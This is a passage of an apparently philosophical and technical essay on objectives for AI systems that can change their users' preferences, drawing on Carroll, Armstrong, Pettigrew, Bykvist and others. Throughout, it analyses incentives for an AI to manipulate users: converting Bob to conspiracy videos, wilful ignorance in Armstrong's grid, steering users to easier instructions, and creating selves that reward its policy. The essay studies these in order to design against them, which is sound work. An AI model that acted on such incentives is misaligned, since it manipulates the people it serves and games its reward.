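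The same limit appears in an experiment that Armstrong and colleagues ran on a small grid, with money to the north of the agent, a stethoscope to the south, a father one square to the west and a mother two squares to the east. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1. When both parents would say "doctor", the ordinary agent avoids asking, remains officially undecided between the two careers and takes the money, for a nominal reward of 4.9. Its true reward is −0.1, since the right answer was "doctor". The agent using the counterfactual method fetches the stethoscope and gets 0.9, so the method does remove the motive for wilful ignorance. When the parents disagree, however, it treats the mother as right only because the researchers' default policy walks east, and it would treat the father as right if that policy walked west.

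Designers also have to work out a great deal in advance, down to what counts as "asking" and as a "parent", because Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable. If Bob can correct the standard later, the AI can try to get him to correct it in a convenient direction.

### Which candidates pass the test

Hedonism and objective list theories easily provide a standard outside Bob's changing rewards. The AI can change how much pleasure or knowledge Bob has, but not whether pleasure and knowledge are good for him.

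Role norms are less secure, because the AI may be able to change which role it is in. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider a system with a reward function R(s, c), where c is the context, such as the user's latest instruction. If the system adds up its rewards across contexts, it has an incentive to get into contexts that yield high rewards, for example by persuading the user to give it easier instructions. Real-time reward creates the same problem, with selves in place of contexts. They propose that the system compare only outcomes with the same sequence of contexts and treat outcomes with different sequences as incomparable. It would then have no consistent incentive to steer the user towards one sequence over another. They say it remains unclear how to engineer this at scale.

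Interviews like Klingefjord's may not pass either. Edelman and colleagues object to value statements drawn from long conversations with AI systems, because it becomes hard to tell a user's own views from suggestions the user merely accepted. They aim this criticism at unstructured text, but it also seems to apply to an interview by a language model, even if the answers are structured.

With informed preferences, the result can depend on which self is idealised. Railton's ideal version of a person keeps much of that person's character, so the AI could in principle change the ideal by changing the character. This isn't a problem if all of the person's selves would agree once fully informed. Bob's selves might well agree, because influenced Bob has false beliefs that full information would presumably correct. Diana's might too, since tired Diana might drop her objection if she could vividly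 imagine how she would feel after a workout.

Derek's selves probably would not. The ambitious one already accepts that poetry may make him unhappy and wants it anyway, and the unhappy one knows what he has achieved. They disagree about whether the achievement is worth the misery, and it is hard to think of a fact that would settle this for both. The designer could satisfy Armstrong's test by extrapolating only from the self who existed before the AI arrived, but that would mean choosing between the selves, which the standard was supposed to make unnecessary.

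### Carroll's reasons for doing without a standard

In an appendix, Carroll and colleagues give three reasons for not assuming access to the person's "true reward function", the one that captures what the person would want the AI to optimise across all their selves.

The first is that a true reward function may not exist. It would require a single correct choice of U, and they question whether there is one, citing their own analysis and earlier philosophical work. They then set this doubt aside and argue as though one exists.

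The second is that nobody knows how to recover it from what people say and do. The usual method assumes that people have full information and choose better options more often than worse ones, with random errors. Carroll and colleagues regard this model as clearly wrong. A system that relies on it may infer that a weak chess player is trying to lose. To do better, a designer needs to know how people's choices depart from what they want. The choices alone don't reveal this, because a bad move could come from someone who wants to win but plays poorly or from someone who wants to lose and plays well. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that, in general, observed behaviour is not enough to separate people's goals from their biases, even with a preference for simpler explanations. Attempts to learn both together have struggled even under favourable assumptions.

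The third reason is that a designer can't avoid the correction by asking a person who has no biases. The ideal judges that Firth, Brandt and Yudkowsky describe do not exist, and no policy would turn an actual person into one.

Only the first of these reasons supports an impossibility in principle. The other two concern whether designers can find the right answer about Bob. If there is one and they can't reliably find it, they face a hard problem of uncertainty, like a doctor with an unclear scan. This is a serious difficulty for anyone about to deploy a system, but it does not mean that every objective fails.

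The difference matters especially here because Carroll and colleagues attribute the difficulty to preference change itself, not to uncertainty. But if a true reward function exists and the designer can't find it, the designer is still uncertain about the most important quantity. Their conclusion requires the stronger claim that no true reward function exists.

Their own analysis only weakly supports that claim. Some complicated U could still give the right verdict in every case, so the worked examples are evidence only against there being a simple correct objective.

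The ideal may also be easier to access than the third reason suggests, since a designer rarely needs to know all of it. To protect Bob, a designer only needs to know that false beliefs are bad for him, and can know this without knowing what an omniscient Bob would want. The fourth restriction in Edelman and colleagues requires only a judgment about whether one value improves on another, which can be fairly obvious even when nobody can describe perfection.

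### Whether an ideal adviser is possible at all

Philosophers have better arguments against the existence of one particular standard, the preferences of a fully informed adviser. David Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) points out that the adviser has to know what each possible life is like from the inside. Reading a report about a life is not enough, so the adviser presumably has to live it. But some lives depend on the person knowing no other way to live. Someone who has already been a novelist in a large city can't find out what it is like to grow up in a closed religious community that has never heard of novels. The adviser could forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but it is unclear why anyone would have good judgment after the shock of recovering them.

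Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), asks why, even if an adviser is possible, its opinion should matter to the person. To appreciate many different lives, the adviser would need sensitivities and traits that the actual person lacks. An adviser with those traits may be so unlike Diana that its wishes for her have no more authority than a stranger's.

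Both objections resemble the problem that the adviser was meant to solve. Sobel's adviser has passed through many selves, each of which changes the adviser, and the final verdict may depend on their order. Rosati argues that a change in the person undermines the authority of the resulting self, which is also the usual complaint about influenced Bob.

A defender can reply that the adviser doesn't have to know everything. Diana is choosing between an evening on the couch and a workout, and she has experienced both. The adviser only has to remember the two clearly, which a human can easily do, and Sobel's difficulty about lives that exclude one another doesn't arise. It does arise for choices that would change the person greatly, such as Derek's. Unfortunately, these are also the choices in which an AI's influence matters most.

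The defender can answer Rosati by pointing to Railton's two-step wording. The adviser considers what it would want if it had to take Diana's place, with her body and her tastes, rather than which life it would enjoy as itself. This narrows the gap between the adviser and Diana, but it doesn't explain why she should defer to a being with such different sensibilities. The defender could also replace the single adviser with a panel whose members each understand some of the lives well. This gives an answer if the panel agrees, but otherwise somebody has to weigh its members against one another, as they would have had to weigh the selves.

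Even if Sobel and Rosati are right, their objections rule out only the standard that defines a person's good by someone's informed opinion. Hedonism and objective-list theories don't define it that way, so the objections don't apply to them.

### When a privileged self leads away from itself

Carroll and colleagues also object to privileged reward for a reason that applies however carefully the designer picks the reward function. Maximising the rewards of one self can turn the person into a different self who dislikes the outcome. They call this influence "towards" the second self, meaning roughly that this self becomes the most likely one at the end and would not have been without the AI. Privileging ambitious Derek has this effect, and they mark the result as undesirable.

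This may not be a fault. If ambitious Derek is right that a life of poetry is better for him, even with the misery, then the unhappy poet is mistaken about his own life, and his low scores are not evidence that the AI has done anything wrong. People going through a hard course of treatment sometimes resent the friend who talked them into it, even though the friend may have been right.

The complaint is persuasive because it counts the poet's scores at the time he gives them, as real-time reward does. Carroll and colleagues are fairly open about this when they make the same point against initial reward. They write that whatever the limitations of real-time reward, it seems undesirable to make someone constantly unhappy for the sake of a goal he no longer has. Many people would agree. But if that is right, ambitious Derek's reward function was the wrong standard, and the example refutes only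 the choice of θ*, not the idea that some standard is correct.

This is easy to overlook because the formula for privileged reward leaves out Derek's misery unless the state includes it. But an outside standard can be any U over whole trajectories, including one that gives his misery as much weight as the designer likes.

Two versions of the complaint survive. The first is that the designer may have picked the wrong reward function, so it is useful to have someone who can object, and the natural candidate is the person as he is now. An AI that privileges ambitious Derek has no reason to listen when the unhappy poet asks it to stop. This is a reason for humility about θ*, but it weakens as the designer's evidence improves.

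The other concerns what can be good for a person. Railton himself thought that nothing is good for someone unless it would appeal to them to some degree, at least if they were rational and aware of the facts. On this view, if the poet would still find nothing to like in his life after careful and informed reflection, the life may not be good for him. Someone who accepts this requirement still has an outside standard, with one more condition added to it.

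### The standard behind the labels

The same question arises about the marks that Carroll and colleagues give each policy. They mark Bob's conversion as undesirable even though one of his selves is delighted, so the verdict does not come from his reward functions. They suggest that a reader might distrust that self because it seems like something that only illegitimate influence could produce. They also suggest that Diana's energised self may better represent her "higher self", and a footnote compares this reasoning to Firth's and Yudkowsky's. So they reach the verdicts that Claim 1 depends on by using the kind of standard that they decline to give the designer.

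Either reading of the marks is awkward for the researchers. If the marks are correct, some standard makes them correct, and an AI that followed it would get those cases right. If the marks only express the researchers' taste, the examples show that eight objectives sometimes conflict with that taste, which is much less alarming. The researchers lean towards the second reading when they add that readers may disagree.

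They can still reply that the standard is incomplete. Someone can be sure that Bob's conversion is bad for him without having a settled view about whether to nudge Diana. Several of the marks are only "hard to assess", which fits this reading. An incomplete standard would not supply an objective for every setting, but it would decide many cases, and the dilemma would remain only in the others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend that AI systems respect gaps of this kind. They think, for example, that if someone has not yet formed a preference between two careers, an AI should not steer that person towards whichever one it has been programmed to rank higher.

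### Choosing between standards

Suppose a designer accepts that some outside standard is correct and now has to pick one. The table applies four candidates to the cases of Bob, Derek and Diana. The entries follow one natural reading of each theory, and a defender might dispute some of them.

| Standard | Bob | Derek | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed preferences | Leave him alone, because the videos are false | No answer if his informed selves still disagree | Nudge her if she would want it on vivid reflection |
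| Hedonism | Convert him if his scores measure pleasure | Leave him alone | Nudge her if she enjoys being energised more |
| Objective list with knowledge, achievement and health | Leave him alone | Encourage him if the poems are good enough | Nudge her |
| Norms of the AI's role | Leave him alone, because a recommender should not mislead | Encourage him if he has asked for help with his writing | Nudge her if she signed up for a trainer |

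The standard in each row could distinguish the two cases in Claim 1, because each standard uses facts that the structure of the cases leaves out. Hedonism is the least reliable way to do this. If the scores measure only pleasure, Bob's and Diana's cases are the same, and hedonism, which then amounts to real-time reward, recommends influence in both.

The columns are more troubling than the rows. Hedonism and the objective list give different verdicts on Derek for much the same reason that his two selves disagree. One side is based on how his life feels, and the other on what he achieves. Using an outside standard therefore replaces the disagreement between his two selves with a disagreement between theories of welfare.

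Defining the standard more carefully doesn't avoid the choice. Edelman and colleagues observe that theories of corrected preferences never themselves explain what counts as "full information" or as a distorting condition, so someone has to decide this on other grounds. Edelman and colleagues' own grammar of values also requires a decision about what a value is. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope that formal systems for reasoning about norms will help, but note that such systems can return several defensible sets of conclusions from the same conflicting premises. They also propose that the people affected agree on the norms for a role, but AI systems may already be influencing those people. Carroll and colleagues think their model would extend easily to a whole society whose shared preferences change.

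A designer might try to avoid choosing by adding an ideal self to the selves that ParetoUD takes into account. As Carroll and colleagues show, the ideal self then becomes one more party that can rule out a policy. Tired Diana keeps her veto, so the AI still leaves her on the couch. It would make more sense to give the vetoes to the standards instead of the selves. The AI could then act when every credible standard rates the action at least as high as doing nothing. Under the table's readings, and if its conditions for Diana hold, the AI would nudge her and leave Bob and Derek alone. But the designer has to decide which standards are credible, and tired Diana, who no longer has a veto, may question the designer's authority to decide.

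Rejecting the first premise therefore resolves the dilemma for anyone who already accepts a particular standard that covers the case. The AI maximises that standard, and no one has to choose between the selves. But a designer who has to serve people with different views of what makes a life go well still faces a dilemma, now over which standard to use. It follows from Armstrong's test that people can make this choice before the AI has had any chance to influence them, which is a practical advantage over choosing between the selves.

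## The view that the selves can be weighed against each other

Groups of people often make decisions without agreeing on what makes a life go well. They vote, or they compare how much each option matters to each member. A designer could treat Bob's two selves as such a group. Their conflict would then be a problem of aggregation, that is, of combining several sets of judgments into one. The designer would have to decide how much each self counts but wouldn't have to decide which self is right.

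On this view, the dilemma comes from the fourth premise, because Carroll and colleagues give every reachable self a say without assuming that anyone can compare the selves' scores. A family would also rarely do anything if it had to satisfy every member and could never weigh one member's losses against another's gains.

### Giving each self a share

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew defends weighing a person's selves at different times against each other in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), a book about decisions that change what a person values, such as becoming a parent or moving to a new country. In his project description at the University of Bristol, he compares the problem to a disagreement among climate scientists about future sea levels. A weighted average of the scientists' individual judgments is a common way to state their collective view. Pettigrew likewise takes a weighted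 average of a person's utilities at different times, where a utility is a number for how much the person values an outcome.

His reason for including other selves is close to a moral one. In a blog post for Cardiff University, he argues that people should take their future selves' values into account because their decisions affect those selves, though they may give their present values a bit more weight. Past selves may also have a claim if they made sacrifices that put the person where they are now.

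Pettigrew has also applied the idea to influence by others. One test of a nudge is whether the people it affects are better off by their own judgment. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein objected that people may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed their values, as in influenced Bob's situation. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew tries to improve the test by basing it on his aggregate of the person's utilities, so that the values the nudge produced are not the only ones that count.

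The simplest version of this view gives each self θ in a DR-MDP a fixed weight w_θ and picks the policy π with the highest Σ_θ w_θ · EU_θ(π), so every self scores the whole run. Privileged reward is the extreme case in which one self has all the weight. Suppose natural Bob has weight w and influenced Bob has 1 − w. A step of inaction is then worth 10w − 100(1 − w), or 110w − 100, and a step of influence is worth −100w + 100(1 − w), or 100 − 200w. Inaction is better only if w is above 20/31, or about 65%, so with equal weights the AI influences Bob.

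Pettigrew's discussion of parenthood suggests another version, in which only the selves who would exist in an outcome judge it. If the AI leaves Bob alone, natural Bob is the only judge, and each step is worth 10. If the AI converts him, both selves judge the result, and each step is worth 100 − 200w. The AI therefore leaves Bob alone if w is above 45%. Two designers who both give natural Bob half the weight can still disagree about converting him if only one of them lets influenced Bob judge the outcome where he never exists.

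### Whose desires count

Philosophers disagree about which of a person's desires matter to a choice. R. M. Hare held that only the desires a person has at the time of the choice determine what is rational to do. In *Prudence*, Bricker (1980) describes a prudent life as one in which the person always acts to best coordinate and satisfy their past, present and future desires.

Counting all past desires equally causes problems. Suppose an atheist has said for fifty years that he wants no priest at his deathbed, but asks for one when he is dying. Under equal weighting, his fifty years of refusal far outweigh his present request. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit limits the problem by distinguishing desires that people want fulfilled only if they still have them from desires without that condition. Someone who wants ice cream tomorrow usually wants it only if she will still feel like it. Alice,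 however, asked her assistant to refuse no matter what she said later. Her earlier self therefore has a stronger claim to be heard than if she had merely once liked salad.

Parfit also suggested a way to set weights. In *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), he argued that personal identity consists of psychological and physical continuity, which comes in degrees, and that its moral importance varies with the strength of the psychological connections. A promise binds a person less if they have little connection to the self who made it. A designer could similarly give a later self more weight the more memories, beliefs and character traits it shares with the present one. Diana after a workout is nearly the same person as Diana on the couch, so her energised self would count for a lot, while Bob with a new view of the world would count for less. These weights suit anyone who wants the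 AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone.

The pattern fails when a large change is good. An adult shares little with the six-year-old she was, and a tutor who followed this rule would give the six-year-old's wishes far more weight than the adult's. The rule also favours the self that exists when the AI starts, so it has some of initial reward's tendency to lock people in.

Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, leaves out some selves. His example is a person who will prefer being unmarried if he marries and will prefer being married if he doesn't. Bykvist argues that what someone ought to do for their own sake depends on how they would feel about each life while leading it, and that how they would have felt about a life they never led is irrelevant. This person's choice therefore depends on how much he would like being married if he married and being unmarried if he didn't, regardless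 of whether each self would envy the other.

### What voting theory rules out

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that a group with at least three options has no fully satisfactory way to turn its members' rankings into a collective ranking. He showed that no rule meets all of these conditions:

- It gives a consistent collective ranking for every possible combination of individual rankings.
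- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how the members rank those two.
- No member is a dictator, whose strict preferences always become the group's.

Some of the eight objectives avoid this result by giving up one of the conditions. Initial reward makes the first self a dictator, and privileged reward does the same for whichever self the designer picks. ParetoUD doesn't produce a complete ranking, since it doesn't rank two efficient policies against each other when the selves disagree about which is better.

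Arrow's rule uses only rankings, so it can't take into account that one member cares a great deal and another hardly at all. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that adding information about how strongly each person prefers one option to another doesn't remove the impossibility if nobody can compare those strengths between people. If the group can compare one person's gain with another's loss, it can add up gains and losses. If it can compare how well off people are, it can choose the option that is best for whoever is worst off.

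Sen's work supports the hope that better comparisons between selves would resolve their conflict. These comparisons may be easier within one life than between strangers, since people who have been both tired and energised can remember something of each state. Carroll and colleagues haven't proved a counterpart of Arrow's theorem for selves. They mention social choice as a field from which designers might learn how to live with impossibility results.

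### When the AI decides who votes

The parallel with voting fails in one important respect, because Arrow and Sen take the list of voters as given, whereas an AI's policy affects which selves come to exist and for how long. An AI could therefore gain support for its policy by creating selves who like it, without winning over the existing ones.

This is how real-time reward overrides the two selves who both want the AI to do nothing. One self scores inaction 5 and influence 0, and the other scores them 25 and 20. Both prefer inaction by 5 points, but the second self's scores are 20 points higher for both options.

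Let c be that bonus of 20. Each act of influence loses 5 points immediately, whichever self is present, and gains c at the next step by making the second self present. If the AI influences the person n times before the last step, the total is 5H + n(c − 5). Influence is therefore optimal if c is more than 5 and the run has at least two steps. But c doesn't affect what either self wants. If the second self scored everything 16 points lower, c would be 4 and the AI would do nothing, even though that self would rank every policy as before.

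With a fixed list of voters, such a bonus would cancel out, because adding 20 to one voter's score for every option leaves the totals in the same order. It matters here because a policy can raise the total by keeping a generous scorer around for longer. Real-time reward therefore requires the selves to share a zero point as well as a unit of measurement. The other objectives differ in what they need, as the table shows. (Carroll and colleagues don't classify them this way, but it follows from their formulas.)

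| Objective | Comparison needed between selves |
|---|---|
| Initial, privileged, myopic, ParetoUD | None |
| Natural-shifts, constrained real-time | A shared unit |
| Real-time, final | A shared unit and a shared zero |

Natural-shifts reward and constrained real-time reward require a weaker assumption about comparing selves, because the AI can't change how much each self's scores count. Under final reward, the AI can change this by choosing which self does the scoring.

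A weighted sum over a fixed list of selves also avoids the problem. If every self prefers inaction, then inaction gets the higher weighted sum of their scores for the whole run, whatever the weights. The example therefore counts against letting the AI's own policy set the weights, not against weighing the selves.

Bykvist's view can be used to defend even real-time reward. In one of his cases, a man would prefer being married whether or not he married. But he would hate his life if he married, and he would love it if he stayed single, though he would love marriage even more. Bykvist thinks it obvious that the man should stay single. Both possible selves prefer marriage, but Bykvist overrides them because the single one would love the life he actually had. Real-time reward likewise overrides the selves who score 5 and 25. If the scores measure how much people like their lives, the AI's choice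 might be right.

Many people believe that preferences determine what is better for someone and that desires determine what is good for them. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist argues that such cases are difficult because holding both beliefs threatens to make a theory of well-being incoherent when preferences vary from one possible life to another. The single man prefers marriage, but his feelings about each life favour staying single. R_θ has the same ambiguity, because one number represents both how a self ranks the options and how much it likes each of them.

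Anyone who defends real-time reward this way has to accept that Bob's conversion looks like an improvement if the only question is how well his life goes by the preferences he has while living it. Influenced Bob loves his videos, and natural Bob's horror doesn't count because he isn't the one living that life. Bykvist is writing about what people should choose for their own sake, so someone can accept his answer without thinking that a company may make the choice for them.

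### Adding up over time

Seven of the eight objectives also add scores over time. The exception is myopic reward, which looks at only one step. ParetoUD adds up each self's scores before comparing policies. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that philosophers dispute this way of measuring well-being. Temkin (2009) argues in *Aggregation within lives* that the objections to adding up benefits across people sometimes apply within a single life too. Simple addition, which Theorem 1 also relies on, implies that a long enough run of mildly pleasant days makes up for any amount of agony at the start.

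Carroll and colleagues reply that the assumption makes no difference, because an objective can score the whole history at the last step however the designer likes. That is true of their general framework, but Theorem 1 and most of the specific objectives do rely on addition, so a designer who rejects addition has a reason to doubt some of the failures.

A defence of real-time reward that Carroll and colleagues discuss in an appendix also relies on addition. It holds that if turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist is really so bad, natural Bob should score it much lower than −100, and lower still as the horizon grows. To prevent constant influence over H steps, he would have to score the first step below −(90H − 100), which is below −800 for ten steps and below −8,900 for a hundred.

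Carroll and colleagues call this strategic voting. Natural Bob would set his score at whatever he needs to win, and influenced Bob could respond by raising his own scores. Natural Bob would then lower his again, and the scores would never settle. This is a good objection to adjusting the scores until the AI behaves well. It also gives designers a practical reason for caution, because they would need to make sure the scores they collect are not set strategically.

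The defender is right, though, that real-time reward counts natural Bob's objection to only the first step of a life spent on conspiracy videos, when he objects to every step. In a weighted sum over whole runs, he gives −100 to each of the H steps, so his total objection grows with the horizon. The selves could still lie about their scores, but natural Bob would no longer need to lie to show that he minds a hundred steps more than one.

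### The cost of a veto

ParetoUD avoids comparing selves by giving each one a veto. This works well for Taylor, whom the AI may encourage to pursue either career. It works badly for the pupil, because the bullied self can block ordinary lessons even if that self never exists.

This weakness is general, as a short derivation shows. (It is not in the paper.)

1. Let Θ be the set of reachable selves, and let D(Θ) be the set of policies that every self in Θ rates at least as high as inaction.
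2. Suppose the AI gains new powers over the person, and the reachable selves become a larger set Θ′ that includes everyone in Θ. Suppose also that the old policies still have the same results and the old selves still give the same scores.
3. To be in D(Θ′), an old policy must satisfy all the selves in Θ and all the new ones.
4. So every old policy in D(Θ′) was already in D(Θ). New selves can remove old policies from the permitted set, but they can't add any.

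Suppose Taylor's AI learns a technique that could make Taylor dread responsibility and want to stay stuck. Both careers would fail the test, even if the AI never used the technique, so the AI may have to stop giving help that was acceptable before. It doesn't necessarily end up with fewer options overall, because new powers may also bring new policies, and some of these might satisfy everyone.

Adding a self can, by contrast, make Pareto efficiency easier to achieve, as Carroll and colleagues point out for selves that no policy can reach. Another policy then has to satisfy one more self to count as an improvement, so a policy that was inefficient may become efficient. This doesn't help either of Taylor's careers, because a policy must first avoid a veto.

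An obvious repair is to give a veto only to selves who might exist under the policy in question or under inaction. Ordinary lessons would then pass, since they don't produce the bullied pupil. Bob would still be protected, because natural Bob exists at the start whatever the AI does. But human reactions are unpredictable, and almost any lesson has a tiny chance of making a pupil hate teaching. If a self with a one-in-a-million chance of existing has a full veto, almost every lesson is blocked again. To avoid this, the designer has to decide how likely a self must be before it counts, which means starting to assign weights.

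### Preferences that settle in

Comparing the selves might be unnecessary if preferences changed only in orderly ways. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker (2013) compares judging an economy by preferences it influences to measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table. He thinks the rod can still be useful if one knows how its length changes.

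In his model, people choose between baskets of goods, and someone who consumes the same basket for long enough develops the preferences that go with it. He calls preferences adaptive if anyone who is used to basket x and prefers basket y would still prefer y after getting used to it. A Berliner who would rather live in Paris, for example, would still prefer Paris after moving there. An improvement sequence is a series of baskets in which a person who is used to each basket prefers the next. If such a sequence could lead back to its first basket, a person could make a series of improvements and end up no better off.

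Adaptive preferences alone don't prevent this. Von Weizsäcker gives an example with three baskets:

| Basket the person is used to | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| A | B, A, C |
| B | C, B, A |
| C | A, C, B |

This person gladly moves from A to B, from B to C, and from C back to A, and never regrets the latest move. To exclude such circles, von Weizsäcker makes three further assumptions:

- **Continuity:** a tiny change in the baskets or the preferences doesn't reverse a strict preference.
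- **Non-satiation:** more of every good is better.
- **Regularity:** if two sets of preferences differ, their indifference curves through the same basket meet only at that basket. (An indifference curve joins baskets that a person likes equally.) With more than two goods, he adds a condition about replacing the middle basket of a three-step sequence with a mixture of the other two.

Under these assumptions, and if preferences catch up with consumption after one period, he proves that adaptive preferences rule out circles. In the other direction, he assumes that preferences are continuous and non-satiated, that there are no circles, and that what people end up buying at given prices doesn't depend on their initial preferences. He proves that there is then a fixed function V such that a person can get from x to y by an improvement sequence exactly when V(y) > V(x). This ranking stays the same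 however the person changes, and nobody has to assign weights to produce it.

In a version of his example with two goods, someone used to the basket (x₁, x₂) scores a new basket (y₁, y₂) by the sum x₁/y₁ + x₂/y₂ and prefers lower scores. The basket they are used to always scores 2. Someone used to four portions of meat and one of vegetables would reject a change to two of meat and five of vegetables, which scores 4/2 + 1/5 = 2.2. Someone used to the second diet would reject the first, which scores 2/4 + 5/1 = 5.5. Each self prefers its own diet, so the two seem as deadlocked as Bob's selves.

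But the meat eater would accept three portions of meat and two of vegetables, since 4/3 + 1/2 is about 1.83, which is below 2. After getting used to that diet, they would accept two of meat and five of vegetables, since 3/2 + 2/5 is 1.9. Here V is the number of meat portions multiplied by the number of vegetable portions, and it rises from 4 to 6 to 10. The sum can fall below 2 only if V rises, so no series of welcome steps leads back to the original diet.

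There is some evidence that preferences are often adaptive. Von Weizsäcker cites studies of consumer demand in which people buy more of what they bought before. Vanberg, commenting on the theory, notes objections to the assumption but thinks it captures an important part of human psychology, since most people tend to value options more highly after choosing them.

But the assumption excludes some of the hardest cases. Derek prefers a poet's life until he has one, and Bykvist's man prefers whichever marital status he lacks. Each man comes to prefer the life he doesn't have, which is the opposite of adapting. He could go back and forth between the same two lives, and every move would be an improvement by his standards at the time.

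Bob's preferences do adapt, but natural Bob would refuse the videos, so the theory doesn't rank his two lives unless there are smaller steps between them. A recommender system could supply those steps by moving Bob from ordinary news to sceptical commentary and then to conspiracy theories, showing him only videos he welcomed given his preferences at the time. Under von Weizsäcker's assumptions, V would then be higher for the conspiracy theorist's life. A higher V means that a series of changes Bob welcomed can lead to that life, and it would take a further argument to show that the life is good for him.

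Von Weizsäcker accepts a good deal of influence. He welcomes entrepreneurs who introduce products that most people would have rejected in advance, if people come to agree that the change was an improvement. Influenced Bob would also say that the change his videos caused was an improvement.

### Choosing the weights

A designer who wants to weight the selves still needs a common scale for their scores. Doubling a self's scores has the same effect as doubling its weight, so a weight of 65% means little until someone has fixed the units. One method is to set each self's worst policy to 0 and its best to 1. Natural Bob then gives constant inaction 1 and constant influence 0, while influenced Bob gives them 0 and 1. With equal weights the two policies tie, and constant inaction scores higher if natural Bob has even slightly more than half the weight. Someone who thinks influenced Bob's enthusiasm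 is stronger than natural Bob's contentment would say that this method discards the most important information.

Some decisions are the same whatever the weights. When both selves prefer inaction, every weighted sum favours inaction, and when all of Taylor's selves think staying stuck is worst, every weighted sum favours a career. Giving the bullied pupil a small weight also keeps her from blocking lessons that help her in every likely future. In these cases weighing does better than both real-time reward and the veto, even if the designer is quite unsure about the exact weights.

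Bob's selves give the same scores as Diana's, so on the original scale the same threshold of 20/31 applies to both. A designer who wants the AI to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana has to put natural Bob's weight above the threshold and tired Diana's below it. Parfit's psychological connections are one possible reason to do so, based on facts that the DR-MDP leaves out. But a designer who relies on them has to decide that continuity matters more than, say, happiness or truth, and make exceptions for children and other people who ought to change a lot.

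Rejecting the fourth premise therefore solves the dilemma when all reasonable weights lead to the same choice. In other cases, choosing the weights amounts to choosing between the selves. According to Pettigrew's project description, most of his book is about how to assign the weights.

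## The view that preferences about one's own change settle the matter

A designer who can't decide how much weight each self deserves could ask the person. Most people have views about who they want to become, and those views seem relevant to whether an AI should help them change that way. Diana may not want a nudge when she is tired and on the couch, yet still wish she were someone who gets up and exercises. Natural Bob may dread becoming a conspiracy theorist even more than he dislikes the videos.

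A meta-preference is a preference about which preferences to have or how they may change. On this view, the dilemma arises because the selves in Carroll and colleagues' formalism can't rate a change from one self to another, so the formalism leaves out the information that would settle the matter. If Diana welcomes her change and Bob rejects his, the designer can treat them differently without weighing each person's selves against each other or choosing a theory of welfare.

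### Wanting to want something

In *Freedom of the will and the concept of a person*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt (1971) distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, from second-order desires, which are desires to have certain desires. People occasionally want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory* retells the example of a psychologist who treats drug addicts and wants to know what the craving is like, but does not want to take the drug. More often, people want a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act, which Frankfurt called a second-order volition. He called someone with no second-order volitions a wanton. Wantons can have conflicting desires but have no preference about which one moves them to act, according to course notes from Pomona College.

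Frankfurt's unwilling addict craves a drug but also wants to refrain, and he wants to act on the desire to refrain. When he takes the drug anyway, he can meaningfully claim that he acts against his will. The willing addict has the same craving but is glad of it, and would try to restore it if it faded. Someone who knew only how strongly each man craved the drug could not tell them apart.

Alice's change of mind about fast food has the same ambiguity. If she still wishes she would not act on her craving, she resembles the unwilling addict, and the assistant has some reason to refuse. If she no longer wants to be so strict, refusing looks more like disobedience.

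Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, brought this distinction into AI research. They define meta-preferences as people's preferences about what their own preferences are or will be. Their examples include people who have racist or sexist instincts and wish they didn't, and people who want to be a certain sort of person even at a cost to themselves. They separate these from "preference-change preferences", which concern how a preference comes about. For example, someone might be happy for a friendly reminder to energise them but resent being tricked into feeling energised.

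Franklin and colleagues also argue that theories of informed or ideal preferences depend on meta-preferences, because the conditions under which a person's judgment counts as ideal depend on that person's meta-preferences. These theories usually trust calm reflection, but some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives.

The economist David George applied second-order preferences to welfare in *Preference Pollution: How Markets Create the Desires We Dislike* (2001). A shop's advertising may create a desire that the customer would rather not have, which the shop then satisfies. If welfare depends only on first-order desires, the sale looks like a gain, but the customer's second-order preference counts against it.

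### What the selves can and cannot score

The objective U also scores the sequence of selves, so a designer can write a view about Diana's change into it. Diana cannot directly express her own view, because a self's reward function R_θ(s, a, s′) covers only the AI's action and the states of the world before and after it. As Carroll and colleagues admit, the selves can express preferences about influence only implicitly, by having reward functions under which influence is optimal.

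The gap is narrower when the state of the world contains enough information to identify which self is present, because R_θ can then rate the self by rating the state. For example, a recommender system's record of what a user has watched might reveal a good deal about the user's preferences.

A self can also rate a change by scoring the action that causes it, as Bob's selves can, but only if the action has the same effect on every self. Suppose a joke about Alice's diet makes her more determined when she is confident and makes her give up when she is discouraged. If nothing else in the world differs, R_θ has to give the joke the same score in both cases, so a self who wants Alice to stay determined can't express that by scoring the joke.

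### Adding a score for the resulting self

A simple extension gives each self a second term:

R_θ(s, a, s′) + M_θ(θ′)

Here θ′ is the self at the end of the step, and M_θ(θ′) is how much self θ values the person being θ′. The formula and the numbers below are not from the paper. To keep the arithmetic short, we set M to 0 for every self when a step ends with Diana tired or Bob natural.

Let m be tired Diana's M for being energised, and k be energised Diana's M for being energised. Suppose the AI nudges Diana in n of H steps. She ends a step energised if the AI nudges her and tired if it does nothing.

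1. Tired Diana gives 10 to each inaction and m − 100 to each nudge. Her total is 10(H − n) + n(m − 100), which is 10H + n(m − 110).
2. She gives constant inaction 10H, so she rates nudging at least as high if m is at least 110.
3. Energised Diana gives −100 to each inaction and 100 + k to each nudge. Her total is −100H + n(200 + k).
4. She gives constant inaction −100H, so she accepts nudging if k is at least −200.

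Constant nudging is therefore optimal for both selves if tired Diana values being energised by at least 110 a step (m ≥ 110) and energised Diana doesn't strongly object to being energised (k > −200). The threshold for m is 110 because tired Diana loses that much when the AI nudges her instead of leaving her alone. If both conditions hold, the case is no longer normatively ambiguous, and ParetoUD recommends nudging.

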